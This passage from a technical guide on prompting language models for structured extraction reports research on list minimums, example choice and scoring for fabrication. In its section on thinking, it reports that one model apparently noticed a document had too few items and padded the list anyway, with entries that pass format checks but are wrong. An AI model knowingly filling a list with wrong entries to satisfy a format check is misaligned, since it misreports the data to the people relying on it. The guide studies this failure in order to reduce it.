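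No study here compares using three labels for missing information with using a single "unknown", so this wording is a starting point. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that effort is better spent on defining the labels than on naming them. If the program will treat all three reasons alike, one label is simpler and gives the model fewer chances to choose wrongly.

The schema allows contradictions, such as `not_stated` next to a quote. A line of code can catch these and send the record to a person. That check can't catch a model that writes `found` and then invents the value, so the program should also confirm that any quoted words appear in the ticket.

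## Asking for a minimum number of items

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave a model an email about a company's legal costs. The sender makes one request, which is for an estimate of how much of the recipient's time will go on "EGM matters". The instruction was to list all the requests, and the schema in the prompt set `minItems` to 3. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, returned three entries:

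1. the sentence with the request
2. the next sentence, which explains that the accounting group knows the figure will be a guess
3. "Thanks, Alan"

All three come from the email, but only the first is a request. (Barali and Paudel picked this example because it shows the pattern clearly, not at random.)

Let $n$ be the number of true items in a document and $k$ the number the prompt or schema asks for. When $k$ is larger than $n$, the list has $k - n$ slots that no true item can fill. For this email, $n$ is 1 and $k$ is 3, so two slots have no true item.

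### How much a minimum adds

The study used 558 real documents, including emails, meeting transcripts, receipts, job ads, medical case reports and passages from novels. Each document contained 0 to 6 true items, and $k$ was 1, 3 or 5. Barali and Paudel ran eight open-weight models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters and registered their main comparisons before the full run. To check the answer lists, each author counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One author's count matched the answer list on 35 documents, and the other's on 38.

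They tested two forms of minimum. A shown minimum is a `minItems` value in the schema in the model's prompt, with nothing to enforce it. An enforced minimum uses the same prompt plus constrained decoding. A list counted as too long if it had more than $n$ entries, not counting repeats and placeholders such as "N/A".

For documents with fewer than $k$ items ($k$ = 3 and 5), 34.5% of lists were too long when the prompt gave no minimum count, which is ordinary extraction error. Showing a minimum in the prompt raised the share to 55.4%, and enforcing it in the decoder raised it to 90.1%. The last figure is expected because the decoder blocks short lists, so the model can avoid padding only by writing placeholders or repeating itself.

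Six of the eight models clearly wrote longer lists when shown a minimum. Gemma 4 31B changed the most, with the share of its lists that were too long rising from 14.4% to 62.5%. The exceptions were the two smallest models. One of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often wrote output that the scoring program couldn't read and therefore counted as an empty list. Without that model, the overall share of lists that were too long rises from 35.0% to 59.8%.

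Minimums of 3 and 5 are rare in practice. Barali and Paudel found that 0.3% of 9,542 public schemas from JSONSchemaBench required two or more entries in a list of strings or objects, while 7.7% required at least one. `minItems: 1` is therefore the more important case. It rules out an empty list, which is the correct answer for a document with no true items. On the 105 such documents, the models listed something 34.9% of the time with no count, 42.3% with a shown minimum of 1 and 82.4% with an enforced minimum of 1. Anthropic's service rejects a minimum of 3 but accepts a minimum of 1.

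Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, which they call the main gap in the study. They left out Claude because a Claude model had helped prepare the answer lists. They also ran six more open-weight models on hosted services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and all six padded more when shown a minimum. The effect therefore also occurs in larger open models, but closed models may pad less, as GPT-5.5 did on PhantomFill's support tickets.

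### What the controls rule out

Showing the models a minimum didn't help them find true items they would otherwise miss, which is one possible benefit of a longer list. They left out 18.2% of the true items with the minimum, compared with 17.0% when there was no count.

To test whether any number in the schema makes lists longer, not just a minimum, Barali and Paudel replaced `minItems` with `maxItems` and kept the rest of the prompt the same. With the maximum, 35.7% of lists were too long, almost the same as with no count.

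Showing models a minimum of $k$ items added 0.62 entries to their lists on average when the document had fewer than $k$ items. When the document had at least $k$, the minimum made lists slightly shorter, by 0.15 entries on average. The minimum therefore leads to padding when the document has too few items, rather than making models write more in general.

A further analysis, not in the registered plan, covered only the documents that a model had got exactly right when given no count. For those documents, 35.2% of lists were too long when the model was shown a minimum, compared with 5.0% when it was shown a maximum. A minimum can therefore make a correct answer wrong, as well as make a poor one worse.

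### Why a source check misses about half the padding

The previous section suggested confirming that any quoted words appear in the ticket. That check catches an invented quote, but padding takes several forms:

- On a receipt with one purchase, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" to the list of items bought.
- On a page of a novel, gpt-oss-20b split one speech into two entries.
- In a patient's list of drugs, Ministral 3 14B added "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)", which the case report didn't mention.

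When models were shown a minimum, about 63% of the extra entries were text from the document that was the wrong kind, like the receipt totals. Barali and Paudel's matching program labelled another 29.5% as invented, but it was least reliable on that label. After a correction based on their own reading, the invented share is 23.4%.

They then tested how many entries appeared word for word in the source, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation style:

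| Type of entry | Passed the check (%) |
|---|---|
| Invented | 0.6 |
| Part of a split item | 52.4 |
| Real text of the wrong kind | 67.7 |
| True item | 80.6 |

The check passed 46.6% of the extra entries when the minimum was shown and 65.6% when it was enforced. It caught a smaller share under enforcement because more of the extra entries were copied from the document. It also rejected about a fifth of the true items, partly because the entries for meetings were summaries rather than copies.

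A source check confirms where the words came from, but not that they answer the question. "Thanks, Alan" really is in the email.

Models often make the same kind of error without a minimum. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had models extract hacking groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on cyberattacks. An estimated 65.6% of the entries were things the report mentioned only as background, and 1.2% had no support in the text.

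Qian also asked models to judge whether an extracted entry was relevant to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 92.5% of the wrong entries that appeared in the report and 93.3% of the correct ones, so its check barely distinguished between them. GLM-5.3-Flash accepted 50.1% of the wrong entries and 87.1% of the correct ones. A second model call can help, but it needs testing on wrong entries that appear in the source text, since invented entries are easier to catch.

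### The remedies and what they cost

Barali and Paudel compared several ways to reduce padding. The middle column covers documents with fewer than $k$ items.

| Prompt or schema | Lists too long (%) | True items left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| Shown minimum | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| Shown minimum plus "fewer is fine" | 31.0 | 24.3 |
| "Up to $k$" in prose | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| "Exactly $k$" in prose | 50.9 | 21.6 |
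| Shown maximum | 35.7 | 20.9 |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1 | 8.6 |
| Enforced minimum, "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 13.6 |

The last column covers every document with at least one item, including some with more than $k$. A model that stays within a maximum has to omit items from those documents, so not all omissions in the "up to $k$" and maximum rows are mistakes.

**"Fewer is fine"** stands for the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." It removed the effect of the minimum on average, but the average hides large differences between models:

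| Model | Too long: no count (%) | Too long: minimum (%) | Too long: with the line (%) | Left out: no count (%) | Left out: with the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4 | 62.5 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1 | 60.9 | 42.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.3 | 44.8 | 18.0 | 13.5 | 26.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2 | 57.8 | 18.7 | 11.5 | 34.6 |

The line fixed the problem for Gemma without any drawback, but removed only half of the increase for Qwen3.5-27B. Olmo padded much less but missed three times as many true items as it did when no minimum was set, which suggests that the line led it to stop listing items early.

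**"Up to $k$"** made more lists too long than giving no count did, even though it states a limit. Models seem to treat $k$ as a target, lengthening shorter lists and shortening longer ones to reach it. The share of lists with exactly $k$ entries rose from 5.6% to 24.0%, while the share with more than $k$ fell from 17.4% to 6.6%. Because it led to fewer very long lists, this wording had the best F1 score over all documents (0.60, compared with 0.53 for no count). It also replaced the instruction to "list all" the items, so the number may not explain the whole change.

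**A maximum** in the schema caused almost no padding, but it doesn't help a model choose the right entries. When Qian capped each list at three entries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision on vulnerabilities, the share of its entries that were correct, rose from 0.060 to 0.381, but its macro-averaged F1 score barely moved, from 0.219 to 0.226. The cap probably cut a few very long lists without helping the model tell the main vulnerability from the background ones. For hacking groups, asking only for the main one worked better than the cap and raised F1 by 0.111 and 0.167 in the two models tested.

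An "N/A" option cut padding under an enforced minimum from 90.1% to 51.0%, still more than with no minimum. The two smallest models hardly used the option. Ministral 3 14B used it too much. Only 24.3% of its lists were too long, but it missed 29.4% of true items, up from 9.9%.

Retrying with the validation error was the worst of the remedies. Barali and Paudel sent each list that was shorter than a shown minimum back to the model once with the error, as many schema-checking libraries do. Among the lists from documents with fewer items than the minimum, the share that were too long rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 11.2% to 44.0% for Gemma 4 31B and from 14.0% to 78.3% for Kimi K3. Most of these lists had been acceptable before the retry.

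Thinking didn't reduce padding here, although it often improves accuracy on problems with several steps. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum, the share of its lists that were too long rose from 43–47% without thinking to 81–83% with it, over three runs. Gemma's share rose slightly, from 61.8% to 66.1%. For almost 90% of Qwen's padded answers, a phrase search found a mention in Qwen's thinking that the document had too few items. If the search is right, Qwen usually detected the shortage and padded the list anyway.

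### Is padding a failure or obedience?

The prompt in this study contained a conflict. "List all the requests" calls for one entry, and `minItems: 3` calls for three. Barali and Paudel decided in advance that a correct answer follows the instruction, and gave these reasons:

- The instruction concerns the document at hand, whereas a developer writes a schema once for a whole pipeline, before seeing any documents.
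- A short list contains correct data, and a placeholder shows that something is missing. A padded list passes every format check and is wrong.
- If the minimum took priority, any filler would be acceptable, including invented entries.

Models that return extra items to meet a minimum may be resolving an ambiguous request rather than failing at extraction. The schema and the instruction are in the same prompt, which doesn't specify which one takes priority. A short list violates the schema, so a program that validates the output will reject it. Some developers also mean what they write in `minItems`. Most of the models wrote shorter lists once they were told that fewer items were fine, which suggests that the ambiguity may have caused the longer ones.

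That explains why the models pad, but a padded list still doesn't satisfy the schema. The schema also described each item, in this case as something "the sender asks the recipient to do or to provide". "Thanks, Alan" meets the minimum count but doesn't fit that description, and a validator can check the count but not the description.

An enforced minimum is different because the model cannot return a shorter list. It could still write "none" in the spare slots, but most of the responsibility lies with whoever set the minimum. Regardless of who is responsible, the database now wrongly lists a sign-off as a request.

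### Numbers in other kinds of prompt

The effect also occurs outside schemas and extraction. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two, so the stated numbers differed by four. Between these versions, the number of errors reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by 3.28 to 3.74. The number reported by the two Gemini models hardly changed, but it was too low with either prompt.

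In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt didn't state how many there were. When told there were six, it reported "theirselves" again, along with four misplaced spaces and an unnecessary article, but still missed the other three real errors. Yang counts the five new items as invented, though the spaces may have been in the text that the models received, since Haiku reported similar ones in another passage without being given a number.

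Giving a low number similarly makes a model report fewer items. In another passage with four errors, Haiku reported 11 errors when given no number and 2 when told there were two.

Even stating the correct number of items in the prompt does little to improve which items a model returns. In a follow-up on 83 passages, stating the number raised a score based only on the count by 0.22 on average, while a score for making the right corrections rose by 0.04.

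In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked language models to list 25 answers from memory to questions that had at most 15, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. The lists usually began with correct answers, moved on to invented ones and ended in repetition.

Models still invented items when the number was removed. When Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them invented more. "Fewer is fine" had the opposite effect on most of Barali and Paudel's models. The models in Ivgi and colleagues' 2024 study were older, and they had to judge the limits of their own memory, which is harder than seeing that an email has ended.

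### Prompts that presume a problem

A review prompt can create similar pressure without giving a number. "Find the bugs in this code" presumes that there are some.

Yang tested a mild version, telling the models that a passage contained errors without saying how many. GPT-5.4 and Haiku each reported about 0.6 more errors on average, and the other four models showed no significant change. Every passage had at least three errors, so the test can't show what happens when models are told that a clean text has errors.

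Security reviews provide better evidence because some of the code is sound. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. One prompt told the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and the other told it to "identify potential violations". With the second prompt, the models flagged 19.6 percentage points more of the vulnerable code on average, but also about 18 points more of the harmless code. The wording made the models flag more code without making them better at distinguishing vulnerable code from harmless code.

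Asking for more detail about a problem can have a similar effect. In Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models judged whether a program met its requirements. When the prompt asked only for yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no, GPT-4o rejected 73.2%. The number of faulty programs it approved, however, fell from 4 to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose much less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. All five models in the study are now fairly old.

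The opposite assumption, that there is nothing to find, can make models miss real problems. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automatic analysis. For some types of design flaw, the models then found none of the real cases.

False findings take time to check. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the open-source project curl closed its bug bounty program after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. In the paper's own system, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the OpenSSL library before a single practical test disproved it.

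A neutral review prompt asks whether there are any problems and makes it easy for the model to answer that there are none. The proofreading prompt in *CLFEC* (2026), a study of errors in professional Chinese writing, tells the model to leave a passage unchanged if it can't confidently identify an error, and to return an empty list if the document has no errors.

### Choosing between no count, a maximum and a minimum

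The choice depends mainly on whether the document or the reader determines how long the list should be.

1. **If the document determines the length, use no count.** This covers most extraction and review tasks, including the complaints in a support ticket. Remove `minItems` from the schema, even if it is only 1, and say that an empty list is acceptable. Since many lists were too long even with no count, it also helps to define the item narrowly and name the likely padding:

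   ```text
   List every complaint that the customer states in the ticket.
   Do not include background, greetings or sign-offs.
   If there are no complaints, return an empty list.
   ```

   (No study here tests this exact wording.)

2. **If the reader has limited room, use a maximum.** A dashboard may have space for only three complaints. `maxItems` is safer than "up to three" in the prompt because it causes less padding. The prompt should also explain which items to keep, such as the most serious ones. If the full list would be useful later, the model can return everything and ordinary code can shorten it.

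3. **If the model is creating the items, a minimum is usually fine.** A request for at least three subject lines for a newsletter has no true count, so there is no set of correct items to run out of.

4. **If missing an item is much worse than checking a false one, an enforced minimum may be worth its cost.** It left out the fewest true items in Barali and Paudel's tests, 8.6% compared with 17.0% for no count. But the lists had 3.2 wrong entries each on average, compared with 2.4, so a person has to review every entry. If the minimum is only in the prompt, add "fewer is fine" and check what it does to the model in use.

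Some developers set a minimum only to catch a model that has skipped the work. It is better to leave the minimum out of the schema and have the program count the entries and send unexpectedly short lists to a person. If the program has to ask the model again, the message should not repeat the minimum. It could ask the model to look for anything it missed and to return the same list if it finds nothing, although Barali and Paudel didn't test this kind of retry.

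## Choosing the examples and templates in the prompt

A prompt can suggest how long a list should be without stating a number. Suppose the help-desk developer adds one worked example, an invented ticket followed by the right output:

```text
Ticket: The kettle in order 2093 came late, the lid is cracked and
  nobody answers your phone.
Output: {"sentiment": "negative",
  "complaints": ["came late", "cracked lid", "phone not answered"],
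  "customer_quote": "nobody answers your phone"}
```

The developer wants the model to learn the layout, but it could also pick up any of these from the example:

- Tickets are usually negative.
- A ticket contains three complaints, each two or three words long.
- Every field has a value.
- "Cracked lid" is a likely complaint.

An empty template shows the layout with placeholders in place of values:

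```text
{"sentiment": "<label>",
  "complaints": ["<complaint>", "<complaint>", "<complaint>"],
  "customer_quote": "<quote>"}
```

A template with placeholders has no example details for the model to copy, but the model may copy a placeholder, and three slots for complaints still suggest that the answer should contain three. A template also can't show how to handle a difficult ticket.

### Early findings

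In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-3 on tasks such as labelling sentiment, with a few examples in the prompt. Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. GPT-3 tended to predict labels that were frequent in the examples and labels that came last. The team measured this bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and then adjusted its probabilities to correct for it. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

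In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. Across 12 models, accuracy usually fell by only 0 to 5 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to lay out an answer.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed layout details such as spacing, separators and capital letters without changing the prompt's meaning. The largest gap between two layouts was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B.

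### Which effects persist in newer models

Random labels still include every possible answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested examples that leave some answers out. Six base models with up to 8 billion parameters were given eight short descriptions, each labelled "dog" or "cat", and then had to label a new one. They labelled 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly when the example labels were balanced, but 0% to 12% when all eight examples were labelled "cat".

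In a version with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the examples made the models 1.6 to 9.4 times less likely to choose it. When the examples used nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave "dog" less than 0.2% of the probability. Liu concludes that models treat the labels they see as the complete list of answers. Random labels cut accuracy in the four-animal test from 78–92% to 45–73%, a larger drop than in Min and colleagues' study.

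With seven misleading examples in the prompt, one correct example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first.

These were all base models, so the results may not carry over to the instruction-tuned models that most developers use. Liu tested two such models with their normal chat formatting, and the gap shrank to 18 points in one and reversed in the other.

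Larger commercial models also favour labels that appear more often in the examples. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to diagnose skin lesions from images. When they raised the share of examples labelled malignant, keeping the number of examples fixed, the models called more new images malignant. GPT-4o and Gemini showed the same effect with chest X-rays, but Claude abstained on too many X-rays for the researchers to measure it. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a weaker bias in larger and instruction-tuned models. No one appears to have published a similar test on models from late 2026.

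A model's tendency to follow the label frequencies in the prompt's examples is useful if those frequencies match the real data. Xu and colleagues advise developers to make them match.

Prompt layout still affected scores in 2025. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between examples on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst scores was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3%, so most characters gave far better results than the question mark.

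Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points. A new line is a good separator if the prompt doesn't name one.

How much layout matters depends on the model. The *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks with five families of layout and found that sensitivity differed sharply between models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No layout was always best, and layout affected GPT-4, the more capable model, less than GPT-3.5. A developer should therefore keep the layout fixed once it works and check it again after changing models.

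### Whether examples improve accuracy

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues described the required format with a schema (a grammar for formats other than JSON), two worked examples, or both. None of these removed most of the accuracy loss. The table covers the six open-weight models on the three reasoning tasks, with one pass, no thinking and no constrained decoding. Figures are percentage-point differences from free text.

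| Guidance in the prompt | Average change | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | −4.1 | −33.0 |
| Examples only | −3.9 | −44.9 |
| Both | −4.7 | −17.0 |

(These averages come from the paper's full results. Its text gives −3.9 for the prompt with both.)

The average scores for giving examples, the grammar or both are too close to favour any of the three, but giving both avoided the worst failures. When only examples explained an XML format, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 44.9 points lower in maths than it did with free text. When the prompt also included the grammar, it scored 3.7 points higher than with free text. Qwen3-8B lost heavily on the logic puzzles when given only the LaTeX grammar, and adding examples cut that loss to 9.7 points.

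Lee and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asked for a format without a schema or examples, so their results don't show how much either adds to a bare request.

Studies differ on whether examples help with extraction. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) used a small model to find concepts in incident reports. Including one example in the prompt raised the model's F1 score from 3.7% to 30.8%, and adding more raised it only to about 32%. Choosing examples that resembled each report did no better than using a fixed set.

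*Problem Solved?* (2025) found the reverse for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on documents with complex layouts. Their average F1 was 0.650 with no examples, 0.589 with one and 0.580 with five. Much of the difference is probably because SmolLM2, unlike these models, could hardly do its task without help.

In *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), changing which three examples were in the prompt changed the results of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Simple examples gave worse results than representative ones, but results didn't steadily improve as the examples became more complex.

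With a capable model, it makes sense to start with no examples and add one if the model gets the layout wrong or misidentifies what counts as an item.

### Examples that show missing information

If every example has all its fields filled, the model may learn that fields are never empty. No study appears to have tested this directly, but Liu's results make it plausible, because a fallback that never appears in the examples is like the missing "dog" label. A schema or instruction that names the fallback might counteract the effect.

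The closest test of adding a fallback example is the five-example prompt from Liang and colleagues, in which one example was unanswerable. It made the untrained 3B model abstain far more often, but larger Qwen2.5 models responded differently. The table shows the change from no examples to five, in percent:

| Model size | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
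|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.4 → 59.2 | 18.8 → 23.2 | 48.8 → 50.4 |
| 7B | 47.2 → 45.9 | 12.7 → 12.5 | 62.4 → 58.8 |
| 32B | 56.9 → 66.2 | 11.5 → 15.0 | 71.9 → 70.8 |

The examples seem to have taught the 7B model to explain its abstentions better, but it didn't abstain any more often. It abstained and correctly identified what was missing on 36.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 2.3%.

For the 32B model, the gain might not outweigh the added mistakes. At its rates, a batch of 1,000 records with 200 missing values would have about 19 more correct abstentions and 28 more mistaken ones. Liang and colleagues also didn't test five answerable examples, so the unanswerable one may not account for the whole change.

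A larger share of fallback examples may make a model abstain too much. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, wrote four prompts in which 0, 1, 4 or 6 of the ten examples had the answer "UNANSWERED". Models refused more questions and gave fewer right answers with the most cautious prompt than with the least cautious one. On average, they were hardly any better at choosing which questions to refuse. The instructions changed along with the examples, so the study can't show how much the examples contributed.

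Those examples also did little to help the model decide when to abstain. The same question about a South African politician is answered with a year in one of the team's prompts and with "UNANSWERED" in another. A ticket example can be more informative because the input shows the reason for abstaining, such as a voicemail with no transcript. Whether such examples help the model abstain in the right cases still needs testing.

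### Copied values and placeholders

Published research also doesn't appear to measure how often current models copy values from an example into an extracted record. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) studied a related task whose right answer was a new combination of parts shown in the prompt. The older Pythia models tended to repeat a combination already shown, while Qwen3-8B tended to give the one the prompt asked for.

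Copying may therefore be less common in newer models when the input contains an answer. The risk may be higher when the answer is missing, because the input has no correct value to use instead of the one in the example.

Models can copy the form of an example without its content. When Liu's examples used the labels "very positive" and "very negative", the models always began their answer with "very", but they still usually chose the right second word if the examples were balanced.

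Placeholders in templates seem not to have been tested either. Models sometimes repeat placeholder text, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash reported "[REDACTED]" as an account balance. A placeholder such as `<complaint>` is safer than `0` or "John Smith" because a program can recognize it and reject the record.

### Revising the ticket prompt

This version replaces the single kettle example with four. To keep it short, the quote field is either text or `null`.

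```text
The examples show the layout. Take every value from the new ticket.
A line of three hyphens separates the examples.

Ticket: The kettle in order 2093 came late and the lid is cracked.
Output: {"sentiment": "negative",
  "complaints": ["came late", "cracked lid"],
  "customer_quote": "the lid is cracked"}
---
Ticket: Order 3310. Voicemail, 40 seconds, not transcribed.
Output: {"sentiment": "insufficient_evidence",
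  "complaints": [], "customer_quote": null}
---
Ticket: Order 6048 came a day early. Thank you!
Output: {"sentiment": "positive",
  "complaints": [], "customer_quote": null}
---
Ticket: Please change the address on order 5127. Your form rejects
  my postcode.
Output: {"sentiment": "neutral",
  "complaints": ["form rejects postcode"],
  "customer_quote": "Your form rejects my postcode"}
```

No study has tested this prompt, so each change is a hypothesis to check on real tickets, preferably one at a time:

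1. **The voicemail example** should make the model use the fallback when a ticket has no usable text. It may also make the model abstain on tickets that are merely short. One example in four is probably more than the share of real tickets like this, so a developer who sees too many abstentions could add more ordinary examples. The voicemail isn't last because the final example may have the most influence.

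2. **The list lengths** are now two, zero, zero and one. If the original example was encouraging padding, the model should return fewer lists of exactly three complaints. Complaints that the model now misses would be a sign that the shorter lists have gone too far.

3. **Swapping the values** can reveal copying. The developer makes a second version of the prompt with a lamp and a "frayed cord" in place of the kettle and the "cracked lid", then runs the same tickets through both. Suppose the ticket with the missing photo comes back with "cracked lid" from the first version and "frayed cord" from the second. If this happens repeatedly, the model is copying from the example. If both versions return "damaged item", it is more likely guessing from the mention of a photo, and new example values won't fix that.

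## Testing a format before relying on its output

PhantomFill's results varied so much by model, format and subject matter that they are a poor guide to how one schema will behave on one model. A developer can test that schema on that model with about 40 tickets and a short scoring program.

### Building pairs of tickets

1. Collect about 40 real tickets that contain the information for every field, and write down the right answers before running any model.
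2. Copy each ticket and remove the evidence from the copy.
3. Run both versions in three formats: free text, the schema with fallback values, and the schema with required fields only. Keep the model, the settings and the question the same, and use the enforcement planned for the live system.
4. Score every field separately.
5. Compare the formats ticket by ticket.

A pair might look like this:

```text
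Original: Order 4417, delivered Tuesday. The lamp arrived smashed
  and I am furious.
Copy: Order 4417, delivered Tuesday. Please see the attached photo.
```

The original calls for "negative", one complaint and a quote from its second sentence. The copy calls for a fallback in all three fields.

The copy of the ticket should resemble the original apart from the missing evidence. Otherwise, the model may abstain for some other reason, such as the ticket being oddly short. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how AI assistants use earlier evidence, matched 100 answerable questions with 100 unanswerable ones that kept the same topic, cues and response format.

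Removing some evidence doesn't always remove the answer. *EviBench*, the product-information benchmark from November 2026, has 1,962 examples that lack at least one source and contain no conflict, and 1,720 of them can still be answered from what remains. To guard against this, Madhusudhan and colleagues also deleted random words from a page when they corrupted its numbers. For tickets, it is enough to have someone who hasn't seen the originals try to answer from the copies, and then to cut more from any copy that still lets them answer.

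The free-text run helps locate the cause of a failure. If the model invents complaints in prose too, it isn't detecting that the information is missing, and a fallback may not help. If it invents them only when the fields are required, the schema is the likely cause.

### What to count

For a single field, let $A$ be the set of original tickets and $U$ the set of copies without an answer. The main measures are:

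$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{concrete values on } U}{|U|} \qquad \text{fallback use} = \frac{\text{fallback values on } U}{|U|}$$

$$\text{over-abstention} = \frac{\text{abstentions on } A}{|A|} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{right values on } A}{|A|}$$

$$\text{format violations} = \frac{\text{outputs that break the schema}}{|A| + |U|}$$

The over-abstention formula gives a slightly high figure because it includes tickets that the model would have got wrong anyway. A disclaimer in a text field, such as "no quote available", needs a separate count because it is neither a fabrication nor a proper fallback.

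The abstention rate on unanswerable questions means little without the rate on answerable ones. In EviBench, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B abstained on 15.9% of the questions that called for abstention and on 26.2% of those that didn't. Its abstentions were worse than random, but a test with only unanswerable questions would have made it look slightly cautious.

A field that gives the reason for a missing value, like the `status` field suggested earlier, should also be scored separately. GPT-5.5 chose the right answer to 86.8% of EviBench's questions but correctly described the state of the evidence for only 38.5% of them.

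### A value, a null and a missing field

Some scoring programs treat an empty field and an absent one as the same thing. The *ExtractBench* that counts omissions and hallucinations separately, which Contextual AI released in February 2026, keeps three states apart: the field has a value, the field is explicitly `null`, or the field isn't in the output at all. An omission is a missing field where the source has a value, and a hallucination is a value where the right answer is `null`. The other combinations follow naturally:

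| The model returned | The ticket has the answer | The ticket lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Right or wrong value | Fabrication |
| `null` | Over-abstention | Correct abstention |
| No such field | Omission | No false data, but no explicit abstention |

A wrong `null` suggests the model looked for the answer and didn't find it, so clearer instructions might help. A missing field may mean the model skipped part of a long schema. If the schema requires the field, omitting it also violates the format.

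Constrained decoding can turn missing values into wrong ones. *LLMStructBench* ran the same prompt, which included a schema and an example, with and without enforcement. Across all models, enforcement cut complete failures from 1,597 to 18 and missing keys or values from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and extra keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Some of these errors came from outputs that would otherwise have failed completely. That can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 14B's perfect outputs fell from 433 to 364 out of 995, because it had only one complete failure without enforcement.

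A single combined score could hide fabrication. To choose between prompting methods, LLMStructBench deducts one point for a wrong value and two for a missing one. A developer worried about fabrication would want a larger deduction for wrong values than for missing ones.

### Keeping unreadable outputs in the count

Suppose a model gets 100 tickets with no answer. It returns 60 readable outputs, 6 of which contain an invented quote, and 40 pieces of broken JSON, all of which contain invented quotes. Its fabrication rate is 10% over the readable outputs but 46% over all 100.

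EviBench's hallucination rate uses the first kind of denominator:

$$\text{HR} = \frac{\text{valid outputs with at least one violation}}{\text{valid outputs}}$$

where a violation means answering when the model should abstain, citing a source that wasn't available, or giving a wrong value. TLive-Omni-9B had the lowest rate of the four open models, at 21.5%, but 101 of its 3,182 outputs broke the schema. Over all outputs, its rate would be 20.8% if none of those 101 contained a hallucination and 24.0% if all of them did. The same calculation for TLive-Omni-4B, which had a published rate of 23.3%, gives 23.0% to 24.5%. The order of the two models could therefore reverse. (EviBench does publish the share of valid outputs and advises reading the two figures together.)

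The effect on accuracy can be much larger. In ExtractBench, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of six models on valid outputs, at 80.4%. When invalid outputs counted as failures, it scored 4.0% and came fourth. Most of its valid outputs came from the easiest type of document, and every model failed on a 369-field schema that accounts for most of the fields. (The published counts give GPT-5 about 66% on valid outputs, not 80.4%, so the paper may have counted fields differently there.)

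Dropping invalid outputs can also make a careful model look worse. With Usman's required-only schema, leaving out Claude Opus 4.8's refusals would raise its fabrication rate from 13% to at least 50%.

Keeping every output in the denominator of the fabrication rate is the better default, but broken outputs then count as free of fabrication. The format violation rate should always appear beside the fabrication rate, and someone should read the broken outputs to see whether they are refusals or malformed fabrications.

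### Scoring without a model as judge

Ordinary code can score most fields in the ticket schema. It can compare a sentiment label with the answer key, check for `null` or an empty list, and search the ticket for a quote, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. Each field needs its own rule, which ExtractBench lets a developer write into the schema. A rule might require an exact match for an identifier or allow a 0.1% margin for an amount.

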